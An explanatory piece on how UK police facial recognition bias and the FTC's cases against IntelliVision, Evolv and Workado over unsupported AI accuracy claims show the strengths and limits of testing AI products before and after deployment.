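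The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold the police use, according to Briefly's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. But the Home Office disclosed that the police setting finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches, which on NPL's figures means a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The department also said the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". At 0.80, one in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the database returns a false match. The real rate could be higher, because the national database has about a hundred times as many images as NPL's.

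Police leaders learned of the facial recognition technology's bias in September 2024, according to DESIblitz, and the police chiefs' council raised the threshold for a match. The share of searches with a possible match then fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change, Wilding and Boffey reported in December 2025 in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

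The complaint was serious because a lost lead can leave a rapist free, but the forces needed to know how many of the lost leads were correct. In NPL's tests, raising the match threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only 8 per cent of correct matches and removed every false one. The drop from 56 to 14 per cent suggests either that most of the lost leads were false or that real images are much worse than NPL's generally good ones. The police could have checked by following up a sample of the lost leads.

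Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, the data-protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that her office had heard about the bias only the week before publication. At the usual rate, forces would have run about 375,000 searches in the 15 months between the police leaders' briefing and publication.

This episode shows a weakness in the duty that Bridges won on. The duty governs only how an authority reaches a decision, so an authority that measures a bias, weighs it rigorously and carries on may well have complied. The Home Office says that trained staff and an investigating officer check every candidate, but NPL tested only the software, so its results do not show how many false candidates those checks remove.

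### The 2026 ruling and the planned law

The next big case was a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition, and it did not test the software either. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge, the force's system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the case, arguing that the policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for.

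The claimants lost on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges found that the policy, which the force had revised in September 2024, set clear enough limits on locations, watchlists and authorisation. The claimants had not relied on the equality duty, and the discrimination arguments they did make did not persuade the judges. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered, including whether the force had done enough to check for bias. Big Brother Watch is raising money for an appeal.

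NPL's test provided little evidence about relatives. It included one pair of fraternal twins, whose scores were normal, and one pair of identical twins, whose still photographs scored between 0.7 and 0.8 when compared with each other. Those scores are well above the usual alert threshold, so a person whose identical twin is on a watchlist should expect to be stopped.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, proposes compulsory, rigorous and independent testing of police technologies for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules. The announcement does not specify how large a difference between groups would be too large. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government would legislate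 through the Police Reform Bill, and that the biometrics commissioner supports the plan but wants clearer safeguards. Until the plan becomes law, British police can adopt a face matcher without an outside assessor's approval, which the EU's AI Act will require for some biometric systems.

There is also a substantial case for using the technology. The Home Office credits fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap.

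### Evidence before the advertisement

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its substantiation rule, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The rule dates from a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy. The claim that a scanner "detects all weapons" is objective because a test could prove it wrong, whereas a slogan like "the scanner of tomorrow" is puffery.

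How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would expect. A company that says "tests prove" must have those tests. Evidence it collects later does not excuse the earlier claim.

The FTC can therefore win by showing that a company lacked adequate evidence when it claimed a face matcher was unbiased, without proving that the matcher is biased. Like the equality duty in Bridges, this substantiation rule makes the party that relies on the software responsible for checking it. But an American company can avoid the rule by saying nothing about bias, while the equality duty applies even to an authority that makes no claims.

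### "Zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision, whose face recognition software is used in products such as home security systems, advertised that the software worked with "zero gender or racial bias". This is the most extreme form of an equal-performance claim. The company also claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, was trained on millions of faces, and had a safeguard that photographs and videos could not fool.

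The FTC announced its case in December 2024, alleging that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its accuracy and bias claims and adequate support for its claim about photographs and videos. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the training set contained images of only about 100,000 people and that test results from NIST, the US standards institute, undermined the company's claims.

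No test could have shown "zero" bias, and even showing that the difference between groups is small takes many comparisons. If the software wrongly matches about one pair of faces in 1,000 in each of two groups, a tester needs about 31,000 independent comparisons per group to measure the difference to within half a false match per 1,000.

IntelliVision settled, and the final order, issued in January 2025, lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. It bars the company from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The company may claim accuracy or lack of bias only if it has competent and reliable testing to support it. The settlement is not a finding of liability, and no court has decided whether IntelliVision's advertising was deceptive or its software biased.

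The British government has since made a claim much like IntelliVision's. In December 2025 the Home Office said that the police could use its new algorithm for searching stored images at settings with no significant variation between groups. Eleven months later, it called its new algorithm for such searches "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". A test like NPL's can support the first statement, but the second omits the settings and claims that there is no difference between groups, rather than no significant difference.

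### A metal detector with a marketing department

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, advertised that its Express scanners would use AI to detect all weapons and ignore harmless items such as laptops and water bottles. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* lists two more claims, that the scanners were more accurate than ordinary metal detectors and would cut staffing costs by 70 per cent. About 800 schools in 40 states used the scanners, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*.

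The FTC alleged in November 2024 that the claims were false or unsupported. In one school, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that was then used in a stabbing. In its complaint, quoted by Inside Global Tech, the FTC said that calling the product a "weapons detection" system was "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detected only metal, and harmless metal objects could set them off.

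Evolv's advice to customers also contradicted its advertising. In 2023 it introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives. According to the FTC, the company said this setting would still miss some knives and cause more false alarms, and might require extra staff. Evolv also advised schools to add conveyor belts so staff could divert harmless items by hand.

The company faced the same trade-off as the police did with their thresholds, because a setting that catches more knives also flags more water bottles. Suppose a school scans 1,000 pupils a day, and one of them brings a weapon once a month. If the scanner wrongly stops 5 per cent of pupils, staff will search about 1,000 bags in 20 school days to find one weapon, and so many false alarms will probably make them search less carefully.

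GovTech's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing* reported that Evolv agreed to a court order without a trial and denied wrongdoing. No court ruled on the allegations, so the settlement is not a finding of liability. The order prohibits Evolv from misrepresenting what its scanners detect or ignore, how they compare with metal detectors, or their use of AI. Certain schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them.

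The commissioners disagreed about giving schools the right to cancel multi-year contracts. Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but opposed this term. The right was useful, though, because a ban on future claims does not help a school that already bought a scanner relying on earlier claims.

### The agency since 2025

Andrew Ferguson voted for the Evolv case before he became the FTC's chairman in January 2025. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes the case as being about "false and unsubstantiated claims". Under him the agency has kept bringing such cases. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, which sold a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing. Workado advertised 98 per cent accuracy, but the FTC alleged that independent testing had found only 53 per cent accuracy on general text.

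The FTC has pulled back in other areas. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of earlier FTC orders that might hold back AI, and in December 2025 the agency cancelled one against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC had accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive, not of advertising without evidence. The rule that advertisers must have evidence for their claims therefore survived the change of policy, but its enforcement still depends on which cases the agency chooses to bring.

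### What a later test can do

Testing a claim after release has advantages over prior review. Useful products reach people sooner, and the tester can examine the claim as the seller made it. Courts and regulators can also get information that a customer cannot. The Bridges case prompted NEC to describe its training data, though only vaguely, and the FTC's investigation found that the millions of faces IntelliVision claimed came from about 100,000 people.

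The main disadvantage of testing after deployment is the delay. Bridges walked past the van in December 2017, won his case in August 2020, and could read NPL's results only in 2023, when they covered a newer and more accurate version of the software. Police had searched the national database for twelve years before the public saw a test of it. Testing first would have taken far less time, since NPL collected its street footage on five days and ran its analysis in about three months.

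Later testing also depends on somebody noticing a problem and being able to act on it. Thompson knew the system had made a mistake because officers stopped him. A woman whose custody photograph wrongly appears on a list of candidates may never find out. The campaigning organisation Liberty supported Bridges. The school in the Evolv case learned from a stabbing that the scanner had missed a knife.

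A single test before release would not have been enough for the police database. At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false matches for any group in NPL's tests, so a reviewer who checked only for false matches could have approved it. Police forces could then have asked for a lower threshold, as they actually did, and brought the bias back without any change to the software. To prevent that, an approval would have to specify the threshold and require a new test before anyone lowered it.
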